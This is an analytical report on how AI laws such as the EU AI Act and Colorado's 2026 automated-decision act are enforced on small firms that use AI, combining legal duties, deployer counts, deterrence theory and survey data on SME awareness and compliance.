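# Enforcing AI rules on the long tail of small deployers

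## Who small deployers are and what the law asks of them

AI laws commonly divide duties between the organisations that build AI systems and those that use them at work. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does this, as does a Colorado law that starts on 1 January 2027. The users far outnumber the builders. Most of them are small firms with no lawyer or compliance officer, and an authority may never contact them. How well the rules work on this long tail, the many firms that each use a little AI, depends on whether the firms know their duties and carry them out when nobody is checking.

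A small deployer might be a firm with 30 staff that hires about five people a year. It subscribes to recruitment software that scores each application and ranks the applicants. The hiring manager reads the first ten or so applications. Nobody at the firm built the software or could explain how it calculates the scores.

In EU law the software company is the provider because it develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The 30-person firm is a deployer. The amended AI Act, reproduced in full in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. The definition doesn't depend on size or payment, so a sole trader who uses a free tool for work is a deployer too. The usual term for a provider in US statutes is "developer".

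Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer becomes a provider, with much heavier duties, if it uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. A system is high-risk if it is meant for a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or credit, or is a safety part of a regulated product. Suppose a firm has a general chatbot rank CVs. A system's intended purpose is whatever its provider specified in the instructions and sales material, and the chatbot's maker may not have specified ranking CVs. The firm has then arguably changed the purpose and become a provider. How far this rule reaches is unsettled, and few hiring managers have probably thought about it.

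### Duties under the EU AI Act

The main deployer duties are in four articles, none of which has a size threshold. The act does make allowances for SMEs (firms with fewer than 250 staff and a limited turnover or balance sheet), but these mostly help small providers. For example, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets every SME that builds high-risk systems run a simplified quality management system. Previously, only microenterprises, which have fewer than 10 staff, could do so. The change does not help small firms that only use such systems.

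Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to every deployer, whatever AI system it uses. From February 2025 it required firms to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, that the people who operate AI for them had a sufficient level of AI literacy. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The EU explained the change in recital 8 of the preamble. Stakeholders had reported that a strict duty did not suit every kind of firm, and data indicated an extra compliance burden, "particularly for smaller enterprises", which the recital does not quantify. The EU also said that firms should treat literacy as a priority regardless of legal duties and sanctions, and asked the Commission and the member states to help with training and information.

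The article used to aim at a result, but its new wording requires effort. An inspector could once ask whether the hiring manager understood the scores well enough. Now a firm can argue that it complied by sending round a training video. A survey that finds high compliance with Article 4 after July 2026 will therefore be weak evidence of what staff know.

Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026 and places many of its duties on providers. For example, the maker of a customer-service chatbot must design it so that people know they are dealing with a machine, but the shop that installs it has no such duty. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. They must also disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text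 and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The 30-person firm probably has no duties under this article. If its software claimed to read applicants' emotions in video interviews, the firm would have a more serious problem, because Article 5 bans emotion recognition in the workplace outside medical and safety uses, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment.

For the screening firm, Article 26 matters most. It binds deployers of high-risk systems, and the act's list of sensitive uses, Annex III, includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The firm will have to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority for it. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the software and report serious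 incidents. If it finds a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the authority. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them, though with subscription software the vendor often does. It must also tell applicants that it uses such a system in decisions about them. If it uses the software on its own staff, for example in deciding promotions, it must first inform them and their representatives.

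Whether these rules apply depends partly on the vendor's judgment. A system for a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. As the European Union restated in 2026, the vendor, as provider, must document that assessment and still register the system in an EU database. Scoring applicants would normally count as profiling, which rules out the exception. Still, a small firm will usually learn its software's status from the vendor, if at all.

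Article 27 also requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. These are public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how, how long and how often it will use the system, which groups it will affect, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system and what happens if the harm occurs. It must then notify the authority of the results. The 30-person firm is not covered if it is, say, a furniture maker, but a care home with 30 staff and the same recruitment software could be, since care can count as a public service.

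Neither Article 26 nor Article 27 applies yet. The Digital Omnibus moved the start for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Union cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as background. Until the duties start, any figure on compliance can only measure readiness or intentions. Data may be thin for a while afterwards too. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules cover operators of systems already on the market before the start date only once the design of those systems changes significantly, and "operators" includes deployers. A firm that bought its screening software in 2026 may therefore have no Article 26 duties until the vendor significantly changes its design.

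In the European Union, small deployers will answer to their national market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems and their users once the systems are on the market. The Digital Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising certain systems built on general-purpose models, but this covers deployers only if they belong to the same undertaking as the provider.

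### Colorado's replacement act

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in 2024 and replaced it before it applied. The 2024 act would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers, and required deployers to run risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), industry pushed back hard, and Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the act's complexity even as he signed it. On 14 May 2026 he signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which drops those duties and relies on notices and individual rights instead.

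The new act covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning one that affects a person's access to education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. The technology's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. The act therefore covers the 30-person firm's software, which ranks applications, but not software that only summarises them for a human reader.

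The firm must tell applicants that it will use the software before using it on them, and a prominent public notice, such as a link beside the application form, is enough. Within 30 days of a rejection, the firm must send the applicant a plain-language account of the decision and the software's part in it, a simple way to request details of the system and the data, and an explanation of the applicant's rights. A firm that fills five vacancies a year, with forty applicants for each, would send 195 of these notices. An applicant can then ask the firm to correct inaccurate data and can ask for human review, which the firm must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, authority to overturn the decision and enough information to understand the software's output, and may not simply default to that output. In a small firm the only possible reviewer may be the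 manager who made the decision, and the act does not forbid this. The firm must keep records for three years.

The Colorado act, as enacted, has no exemption for small employers, though some commentary reports one. It defines a deployer as any person doing business in Colorado who deploys covered technology. The confusion may come from the 2024 act, which spared deployers with fewer than 50 employees some of its duties. The enacted exemptions go by sector and do not extend to hiring. For example, a dental practice under federal health privacy law is exempt from most of the act for decisions about patients but is covered when it screens job applicants.

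California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they fall under the state's privacy act, which applies only to businesses above certain thresholds of revenue or data. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) observed in *A view from DC* that many automated systems may fall out of scope for that reason alone. A typical 30-person firm would not be covered. Such a threshold removes much of the enforcement problem, but it leaves applicants to small firms without the rules' protection.

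The weight of the Colorado duties depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists 11 August 2026 as the filing date of the first draft and 26 October as the date of the public hearing. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected to several provisions of the October draft on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. One provision would require deployers to name each source of personal data and would presume that they know where their vendor got its information. The Chamber has an interest in lighter rules, but the difficulty is real for a firm that cannot see inside its own software. The statute itself requires less, since deployers owe these details only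 as far as the developer has supplied them.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The act gives rejected applicants no new right to sue, but they keep their rights under anti-discrimination law. Until 2030, the attorney general must first send a notice and allow 60 days to cure the violation, if it can be cured and was neither knowing nor repeated. The Colorado General Assembly appropriated $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. The attorney general's department can also draw on other staff, but the legislature was clearly not planning for inspections.

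Enforcement may not begin on 1 January in any case. In April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, challenged the 2024 act in federal court, and the parties agreed to a stay. The order, reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars the attorney general from starting an investigation or enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. It also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, and its wording does not limit the stay to xAI. Read in full, the sentence setting the deadline for that request gives xAI 28 days from the final adoption of rules implementing the act or its replacement, although Davis Wright Tremaine took the deadline to be 11 June. The rules were still in draft in late October, and the docket showed no request by 16 November. Unless the court rules very quickly,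 the attorney general will be unable to enforce the act during its first weeks or months, or to pursue violations from that period later.

Crenshaw quotes a cover letter in which the attorney general's office promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adapt, and complains that the promise isn't binding. Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold* reported that Griswold won the November election for attorney general. She could keep the policy or drop it, which strengthens Crenshaw's complaint.

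### How many deployers there are

No authority keeps a register of deployers, so the counts have to come from business surveys. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms with 10 or more staff used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Large firms were about three times as likely to use it as small ones, but most users are still small firms because there are so many more of them, as the table shows. The last column is Eurostat's usage rate multiplied by the approximate number of firms in each size class.

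| Staff | Firms in the EU (approx.) | Share using AI, 2025 | Firms using AI (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–49 | 1,250,000 | 17% | 210,000 |
| 50–249 | 210,000 | 30% | 65,000 |
| 250 or more | 45,000 | 55% | 25,000 |
| All with 10 or more | 1,500,000 | 20% | 300,000 |

About seven in ten of these deployers have fewer than 50 staff, and more than nine in ten have fewer than 250. The true number of deployers is certainly higher. Use was rising fast when Eurostat took the survey, and a manager may not know or report that an employee drafts letters with a chatbot. The survey also omits finance, health care, education and public administration, where many of the listed high-risk uses occur.

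The table's largest omission is microenterprises, which have fewer than 10 staff. They make up over nine in ten of the EU's more than 30 million businesses. If just one in twenty of them used AI at work, they would add roughly 1.4 million deployers, more than four times the table's total. Many are self-employed people who never hire anyone, so the rules on recruitment software would rarely apply to them. The literacy duty still covers them, at least when someone else operates AI on their behalf.

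The American picture is similar. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, 18% of firms use AI. Weighted by employment, the figure is 32%, because large employers are more likely to use it. The country has roughly six million employer firms, so 18% is about 1.1 million deployers. Most of these must be small, since close to nine in ten employer firms have fewer than 20 workers.

Only a small part of this use falls under the heavier duties. Firms mostly use AI to write text, answer customers, market products or handle paperwork, and none of that is high-risk in itself. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. If the same share of the 300,000 EU firms in the table used high-risk AI, 15,000 to 45,000 would have Article 26 duties. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, since the Commission was counting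 applications and a firm may use several.

Firms also find it hard to tell whether their own systems are high-risk. In 2023 appliedAI, a German industry initiative, applied the act's draft rules to 106 AI systems used in companies. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. A manager with 30 staff and a software subscription will do worse than appliedAI's specialists, so an authority looking for the firms with Article 26 duties would have to search among a much larger number that have almost none.

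### Awareness, compliance rate and enforcement reach

Statements that small firms "comply" with a law, or "ignore" it, tend to run together quantities that can differ widely.

Awareness is the share of covered firms that know a rule exists and that it applies to them. The second condition is harder to meet. The hiring manager may have read about the AI Act but think it applies only to companies like OpenAI, or may not realise that the recruitment software contains AI. Surveys often ask only whether respondents have heard of a law, which gives a higher figure.

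The compliance rate is the share of covered firms that meet a stated duty, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the duty and how compliance was measured. Anyone with a browser can check whether an employer has posted Colorado's public notice. But it is nearly impossible for an outsider to establish whether the person who reviews a rejection reconsiders it or just confirms the score, and the firm's own answer is weak evidence. A 30-person firm can also meet the notice duty without having heard of it, if the vendor ships the software with the notice switched on.

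Enforcement reach is the share of covered firms that an authority or claimant inspects, investigates, fines or sues in a year. If reach is 1% and every firm faces the same risk, independent from year to year, a firm has a 90% chance of going ten years without contact (0.99 to the tenth power). At a reach of 0.1%, the chance is 99%. Actual risks are uneven because complaints and publicity draw authorities to some firms and away from others. A small employer with five vacancies a year generates few complaints.

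Colorado should supply some of the first official enforcement figures for an AI law of this kind. From January 2028, the Colorado General Assembly requires a yearly report on the actions the attorney general has filed and the cure periods the office has offered, with separate figures for developers and deployers. Calculating the share of firms affected will also require an estimate of how many Colorado firms use covered technology, which the act does not require anyone to produce.

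## What theory predicts about small firms

Economists and scholars of regulation have long asked whether firms obey the law when an authority is unlikely ever to contact them. They disagree about whether firms break rules because they have judged the risk worth taking, don't know the rules or can't carry them out, and therefore about what would change firms' behaviour.

### The deterrence model

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. Offenders may have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits.

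Environmental economists turned this idea into a rule for firms, which Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, took as the benchmark for his survey of the field. A firm complies if

cost of compliance ≤ chance of a penalty × size of the penalty.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Since costs vary from firm to firm, the compliance rate is the share of firms whose costs are no higher than this penalty. The simplest form of the rule assumes that firms care only about their average financial outcome.

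Suppose the 30-person firm with the recruitment software has a turnover of €2 million, and that complying with Article 26, once it applies, will cost it €3,000 a year, mostly in staff time. These figures and the detection rate below are illustrative. Under *Article 99* of the amended AI Act, a breach of Article 26 or Article 50 carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for a large company but the lower for an SME, so this firm's maximum fine is 3% of €2 million, or €60,000.

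If the authority detects a violation at one such firm in 1,000 each year and always imposes the maximum fine of €60,000, the expected fine is €60. Ignoring the law saves a firm €3,000, so the model predicts that the firm will not comply. Compliance pays only if the yearly chance of detection is at least 5% (3,000 divided by 60,000), fifty times the assumed rate.

Even €60 is a high estimate, because authorities rarely have reason to impose the maximum fine on a small firm. Under Article 99, they must consider the firm's size, whether it acted negligently or intentionally, how far it cooperated and what it did to limit the harm. With a fine of €6,000, the break-even chance rises to 50%. But legal fees and management time spent on an investigation also raise the expected loss from breaking the rules, as does the risk that a rejected applicant sues for discrimination.

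The smallest firms have the weakest incentive to comply, because the maximum fine shrinks with turnover while much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If compliance costs the same €3,000, a firm with a turnover of €20 million would break even at a 0.5% chance of detection. A sole trader with a turnover of €100,000 faces a maximum fine of €3,000, and so would break even only if detection were certain.

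Article 99 sets no EU-wide cap on fines for breaching the AI literacy duty in Article 4 or the impact assessment duty in Article 27. Member states must set their own penalties for these breaches, so the expected fine for ignoring the literacy duty depends on the country. They must also consider the economic viability of SMEs when imposing penalties.

### Why higher fines may not help

In theory, the SME rule alone determines the outcome in this example. If the firm faced the higher of the two limits, its maximum fine would be €15 million and its expected fine €15,000, five times the cost of compliance. Becker's theory gives some support to applying the higher limit. Inspections use up public money, whereas a fine transfers money from the offender to the state. If offenders are neutral about risk, the cheapest way to deter them is to catch very few and fine those heavily.

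But a firm with a turnover of €2 million can't pay €15 million. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose. In his model of accidents, the socially best level of care x minimises x + p(x)ℓ, where p(x) is the chance of an accident and ℓ is the harm. A risk-neutral party with assets y smaller than ℓ instead minimises x + p(x)y. It takes less care than it should, and none at all if its assets are low enough.

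If the example firm's owners would lose €300,000 in a bankruptcy, no fine, however large, can raise their expected loss above €300 a year at a detection rate of 1 in 1,000. The break-even chance of detection would fall from 5% to 1%, still ten times the assumed rate. The existing cap of 3% of turnover keeps most fines within a small firm's means, so the judgment-proof problem is mainly an objection to raising the cap.

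Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a party that takes due care owes nothing, than under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes. The negligence rule gives parties a stronger incentive to take care, so some take full care even though their assets are smaller than the harm. Deployer duties resemble a negligence rule in this respect, since a compliant firm owes no fine. Shavell considered remedies including compulsory insurance, direct safety regulation and extending liability to others who have assets at stake and can control the party that causes the harm. Insured firms may take less care than before if the insurer can't observe how careful they are. Extending liability would suit recruitment software where the vendor controls the notices, logs and default settings.

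Higher fines can also undermine a duty to report incidents. Heyes described a model by Livernois and McKenna in which firms must report their own breaches and then fix them. If the penalty for a reported breach is too high, firms stop reporting, and more breaches go uncorrected. In Heyes's own earlier model, firms respond to frequent inspections or stiff penalties by making themselves harder to inspect. A small deployer could easily do this by keeping no record of how it used the software's scores.

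There are also political limits. The economist Winston Harrington, quoted by Heyes, warned that severe but rare penalties "might seem capricious and unfair". Becker himself noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction deters more than the size of the punishment. Later evidence is mixed, according to *Certainty of Punishment*.

### Harrington's puzzle

Harrington pointed out in 1988 that many firms obey rules that are rarely enforced, which the deterrence model alone does not explain. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it found, and the expected penalty for those it did pursue was small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied most of the time. Heyes gives Harrington's figures for Connecticut, where an average year had 800 known violations but only 21 penalties. The average penalty was $221, so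 penalties came to less than $6 per known violation.

Poor measurement may explain some of the puzzle. Agencies usually count a firm as compliant until they prove otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that only 3% of the sites listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. An early White House study found 65% of industrial sources in violation, but for only 11% of the time. Those sources look mostly non-compliant when measured by the share in violation, but mostly compliant when measured by time in violation.

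Harrington's own explanation was targeted inspection. In the simplest version of his model, the agency sorts firms into two groups by the result of their last inspection. If it finds a violation at a firm in the good group, it moves the firm to the bad group without a fine. The next violation it finds there brings the maximum fine. A firm in the bad group can return to the good one by passing an inspection, so it complies both to avoid the fine and to regain lenient treatment. If returning were worth €15,000 to the example firm, complying in the bad group would be worthwhile at a 4% chance of inspection (3,000 divided by 75,000) instead of 5%.

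The result is somewhat fragile. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that it relies heavily on firms being identical and on the agency knowing their costs. In a laboratory experiment, *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) found that compliance responded less sharply than the model predicts. A more basic difficulty with small deployers is that the agency has to know which firms exist and return to those that fail. It can do this with factories that hold permits, but no authority has a list of deployers, and at a reach of 1 in 1,000 almost none of them would ever enter the bad group.

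Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, proposed instead that agencies trade leniency on one rule for compliance with another. Suppose a firm faces two rules, each costing 15 to obey, and the agency can fine it at most 10 per rule. If the agency punishes every violation, the firm breaks both rules and pays 20 in fines. If the agency offers to overlook one violation as long as the firm obeys the other rule, the firm accepts, because 15 is less than 20. This too requires a continuing relationship, which a furniture maker with one AI subscription is unlikely to have with its market surveillance authority.

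Reputation is one reason a firm might comply even without an inspector. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham, 2009) uses the term "social license pressures" for the risk that customers, neighbours or others will react badly. These pressures are probably weak for a small employer that screens applicants with software, because rejected applicants seldom know how the firm ranked them and its customers have little reason to ask. A large business customer could exert more pressure by asking its suppliers how they use AI.

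Many managers also feel that they ought to obey the law. *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Winter and May, 2001), a study of Danish farmers, found that duty and social motives did as much for compliance as calculation. *Compliance Motivations* (May, 2004) likewise stressed the role of good intentions and a sense of obligation in homebuilders' compliance with building codes. Such motives could sustain compliance across the long tail at almost no public cost. But economists including Bruno Frey have warned that coercion can crowd them out, as people who once obeyed willingly start to treat the fine as a price. A sense of duty also can't help if the manager doesn't know the rules exist.

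Firms may also overestimate the risk. The example firm would comply if its manager believed that the chance of detection was 5%, even though the true chance was 0.1%. Publishing a rule may suggest that somebody will enforce it, an effect that Thornton and Kagan (2005) call "implicit deterrence". This kind of compliance is likely to be highest when a law is new and much discussed, and to fade as firms notice that nothing happens to those that ignore it.

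### Ignorance and lack of capacity

Unlike these explanations, a rival account starts from firms that don't know the rule. In *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, Brehm and Hamilton (1996) examined the Toxics Release Inventory, a US scheme that requires facilities to report the toxic chemicals they release. Like many AI duties, the law required firms to provide information, and outsiders couldn't easily tell which firms it covered. Using 1991 data on Minnesota facilities, they jointly estimated whether the law covered a facility, whether the facility violated it and whether the EPA detected the violation. Estimating these together matters because known violators aren't representative of all violators.

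Brehm and Hamilton found that factors linked to ignorance explained violations better than factors linked to evasion. The violators tended to be small facilities that released or transferred small amounts of toxins. The study inferred ignorance from the facilities' characteristics, which leaves some doubt, since a small facility may also be more confident that nobody will check. Still, the study covers a type of duty and firm close to those at issue with AI.

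In the Danish study, Winter and May found that awareness of the rules was critical to farmers' compliance. They treated the capacity to comply as a separate condition. This distinction matters for AI because a hiring manager may know that Article 26 requires competent human oversight but have nobody to assign to it and no way to judge whether the software's scores make sense.

A firm complies with a duty only if it knows about the duty, can carry it out, and chooses to. Suppose that 30% of covered firms know about a duty, half of these can carry it out, and 80% of those choose to. The compliance rate is then 12%. Fines that persuaded every informed and capable firm would raise it only to 15%. Informing every firm would raise it to at most 40%, and probably less, because firms that find out for themselves are likely to be more able and more willing to comply than the rest. *Information, interests,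 and environmental regulation*, another study of Danish farmers, found that information helped bring about compliance but had limited influence.

Defenders of the deterrence model can reply that ignorance is partly a choice. If finding out about the AI Act takes a manager a day, and the expected fine is €60, staying ignorant is sensible. Becker's theory doesn't assume perfect knowledge, and it could accommodate firms that learn only as much law as is worth learning. If so, more inspections and bigger fines would raise awareness as well as willingness to comply. But this works only if firms hear about the enforcement, and a manager who has never heard of the act probably won't.

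### Advice first, sanctions later

In *Responsive regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) tried to settle a long dispute between those who trusted only tough sanctions and those who preferred persuasion. They argued that regulators should start with advice and, if the firm doesn't improve, move on to warnings, then fines, and finally measures that can put the firm out of business. Once the firm cooperates, the regulator returns to a gentler approach. Most cases should end at the advice stage, partly because firms know the penalties will escalate if they don't improve.

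This approach suits a mix of ignorant, willing and calculating firms because the regulator needn't know in advance which kind each firm is. An ignorant firm corrects itself after advice, and a firm that still refuses has shown that it needs a penalty. Winter and May's results only partly fit this idea. They found that formal, rule-bound inspection helped up to a point and that coercion could backfire, but they read their findings as evidence against the supposed benefits of flexible enforcement. In *Regulatory enforcement and compliance*, an earlier article on the same Danish rules, May and Winter (1999) found that municipal agencies' enforcement choices mattered more than individual inspectors' style.

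AI laws already contain parts of this sequence. Article 99 lets member states use warnings and other non-monetary measures as well as fines. Colorado's act goes further by giving firms a 60-day cure period, so a firm that has never heard of the act risks almost nothing before the first letter. A manager who studied the act and gambled on not getting caught could lose the right to cure if the attorney general can prove the violation was knowing. If each of the 195 missing rejection notices counted as a separate violation, that manager's firm would on paper face up to $3.9 million in penalties.

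Ayres and Braithwaite's sequence starts only when the regulator makes contact. A regulator with a small staff and no register of deployers can't visit each firm to advise it, or escalate against firms it has never found. It would have to give advice in bulk, through letters, trade associations, accountants or the software itself, and reserve individual attention for firms that draw complaints.

### Telling the accounts apart

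Each account implies that a different measure would raise compliance most, and some findings would count against each.

| Account | What should raise compliance most | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | More inspections, or larger fines that firms can pay | Compliance stays the same when firms know that inspections have increased |
| Duty and reputation | Publicity, and the example of similar firms | Firms that know the rule and can afford it still ignore it |
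| Ignorance | Telling firms that the rule applies to them | Informed firms comply no more than uninformed ones |
| Lack of capacity | Templates, training and practical help | Help adds nothing to information alone |
| Responsive regulation | Advice backed by a credible threat | Advice works equally well without the threat |

Comparing cheap duties with expensive ones is another way to test whether small firms break the rules out of calculation or ignorance. At an expected fine of €60, the deterrence model still predicts that firms will carry out any duty that costs less than €60, such as posting a ready-made notice on a website. A missing notice is also easier to detect than poor human oversight, which strengthens the prediction. Firms that weigh costs against fines should therefore meet cheap, visible duties and neglect expensive, hidden ones. Firms that don't know the rules should miss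 both kinds, except where a vendor has switched the notice on for them. If many small firms fail to post a notice that costs them nothing, calculation is a poor explanation for their noncompliance.

Evidence on letters and inspections is harder to interpret, because either can affect compliance in several ways at once. A manager who receives a letter from an authority learns that a rule exists, may learn how to follow it, and has reason to think someone is watching. If compliance then rises, the result fits every account in the table. Distinguishing between the accounts requires trials in which some firms receive only information, others also receive practical help or a warning of inspection, and a control group receives nothing.

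## What small firms say they know and do: surveys and interviews

Most evidence on small firms' awareness of AI rules comes from surveys and interviews. Surveys can reach firms that no authority has contacted, but they rely on managers to report their own compliance with laws they may not have read. The questions also need to distinguish between having heard of the AI Act, knowing that it applies to the firm and acting on it.

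### Hearing of the AI Act

In June 2025 the Netherlands Chamber of Commerce, KVK, used its regular online survey to ask 651 entrepreneurs, who were self-employed or ran small or medium-sized firms, about the AI Act. The act had been in force for ten months and its literacy duty had applied for four, but half did not know the law and only 7% were well informed.

German firms had reported greater awareness of the act nine months earlier. The digital industry association Bitkom (2024) reported in September 2024 that 24% of firms had never heard of it. The sample was 602 firms, according to Silicon Saxony's English summary, *Bitkom* (2024). Bitkom surveys firms with 20 or more staff, whereas KVK includes people who work alone, so firm size probably explains much of the difference. Few firms in either country knew the law well, and in Germany only 3% had dealt with it in depth.

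The AI Chamber, an industry body, surveyed more than 3,200 SMEs in 11 countries further east (The Recursive, *Using AI ≠ Using It Well*). According to Outsourcing Today's article *AI Chamber*, 39% of SMEs across the region were familiar with the AI Act, compared with 36% in Romania.

Luxembourg's national industry federation, FEDIL, surveyed 136 companies between January and March 2026, about half of which had no more than 50 staff. In *AI and GenAI in Luxembourg Industry* (2026), FEDIL reported that familiarity with the act had risen since 2025 from a low base, but that a substantial share of companies, especially smaller ones, remained unfamiliar with it. The share of firms with up to 50 staff was 21 percentage points higher than in the previous year's sample, which should have lowered average familiarity, but the share of technology companies also grew, which should have raised it. The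 rise in familiarity is plausible, but its size is hard to estimate from so few respondents.

### Knowing that it applies

Four in ten of the Dutch entrepreneurs did not know whether the AI Act would affect them. Among firms with 10 or more staff, 44% expected some impact, compared with 22% of smaller firms. Some of those who expected no impact were right, because a firm that uses no AI has no deployer duties, and only three in ten entrepreneurs used applications such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot.

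Bitkom (2026) reports a German telephone survey of 604 firms with 20 or more staff, conducted in mid-2025. Of these firms, 36% used AI, but only 23% said the act affected them as users. Another 30% were still checking, 32% said it did not affect them and 11% had not looked at it.

The literacy duty already covered every firm that used AI, so at least 36% of the firms should have said that the act affected them, but only 23% did. Even if all of those were current users, at most 64% of users knew that the act applied to them (23 divided by 36). The true share is probably lower, because 47% of the firms were planning or discussing the use of AI and some of these may have counted themselves as affected. The 36% figure for users is also likely to be too low, since a quarter of the firms reported that staff used generative AI the firm had not provided, either widely or in isolated cases.

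Firms that thought the act affected them often seem to have misunderstood how. Bitkom asked 138 of them how many of their AI systems would count as high-risk. About 70% expected at least one, 2% expected none and the rest gave no answer. The 70% figure is hard to reconcile with the Commission's estimate that 5 to 15% of AI applications are high-risk, or with how German firms use AI. Of those that do, 88% used it in customer contact and 57% in marketing, but only 14% in their personnel departments. Some other uses can also be high-risk, and firms may have been thinking of future systems. Still, many managers probably either overestimate the risk class of ordinary software or assume that the act concerns only high-risk systems. A manager who assumes the act covers only high-risk systems, and correctly concludes that the firm's chatbot isn't one, will overlook the literacy duty.

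A survey on the Cyber Resilience Act, another new EU law, also found that far fewer firms understood the law than had heard of it. The act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as software and connected devices. It binds manufacturers, importers and distributors, so the small firms it covers resemble AI providers more than deployers. Its main duties start in December 2027, the same month as those for listed high-risk AI uses. *SME CRA Survey Report* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, covers 194 SMEs surveyed in February and March 2026. Of these, 66% had heard of the law, but 20% were unsure whether it covered them. Only 13% said they had a good or very good understanding of the documentation it requires, and 14% said the same of conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the rules.

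Awareness rose steeply with firm size, from 62% of microenterprises to 74% of small firms and 94% of medium-sized ones. These figures average about 78%, so ENISA seems to have calculated the breakdown on a different base from the 66% total, and the differences between sizes are more informative than either overall figure. Staffing may explain part of the gap. Among medium-sized firms, 93% had an employee responsible for cybersecurity, while 57% of microenterprises had nobody in that role. A firm without such a person has nobody assigned to notice a new law, and the 30-person firm with the recruitment software is in much the same position with AI.

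### Acting on it

Only 2 to 3% of the Dutch entrepreneurs were actively preparing for the AI Act, and more than half had no plans to. These figures again include firms without AI, so the share preparing could be higher among deployers. Even if all those preparing were among the three in ten who used AI tools, they would make up at most 10% of users. By the same reasoning, at most 23% of users were well informed. KVK reported that firms with 10 or more staff were more likely to expect consequences, but virtually none of them were taking measures.

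Training is the only deployer duty on which several surveys have collected figures. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which has been preparing the country's enforcement of the AI Act, commissioned telephone interviews with 808 firms of all sizes between October and December 2024. *KI in Unternehmen* (2025) reports that 57% of firms using or planning to use AI took no steps to build staff skills in it, while 28% took steps for all the staff concerned and 15% for some. The Act's literacy duty started two months after the interviews ended, so these figures are a baseline and don't measure compliance.

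The pattern by size is less simple than for awareness. Almost a third of microenterprises took steps for all the staff concerned, about the same share as among large firms and roughly twice the share among small and medium-sized ones. In a three-person firm, this may mean only that the owner and one colleague watched a video. Large and medium-sized firms much more often trained selected employees.

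The table shows the answers that can be compared by firm size. For the skills question, it combines firms that took steps for all the staff concerned with those that did so for some.

| Answer | Under 10 staff | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects the AI Act to have an impact (KVK, 2025) | 22% | 44% for all firms with 10 or more | – | – |
| Takes steps on AI skills, among firms using or planning AI (Bundesnetzagentur, 2024) | about 40% | 44% | 58% | about 78% |
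| Had heard of the Cyber Resilience Act (ENISA, 2026) | 62% | 74% | 94% | – |

By mid-2025, after the duty had begun, 54% of the German firms in the Bitkom survey said they trained at least some staff in AI, and 43% said they trained nobody. The 54% is not directly comparable with the 43% of firms in the official survey that took steps in late 2024, because the two surveys cover different firms. Bitkom surveyed firms with 20 or more staff, whether or not they used AI, so it left out the microenterprises that weigh heavily in the official survey.

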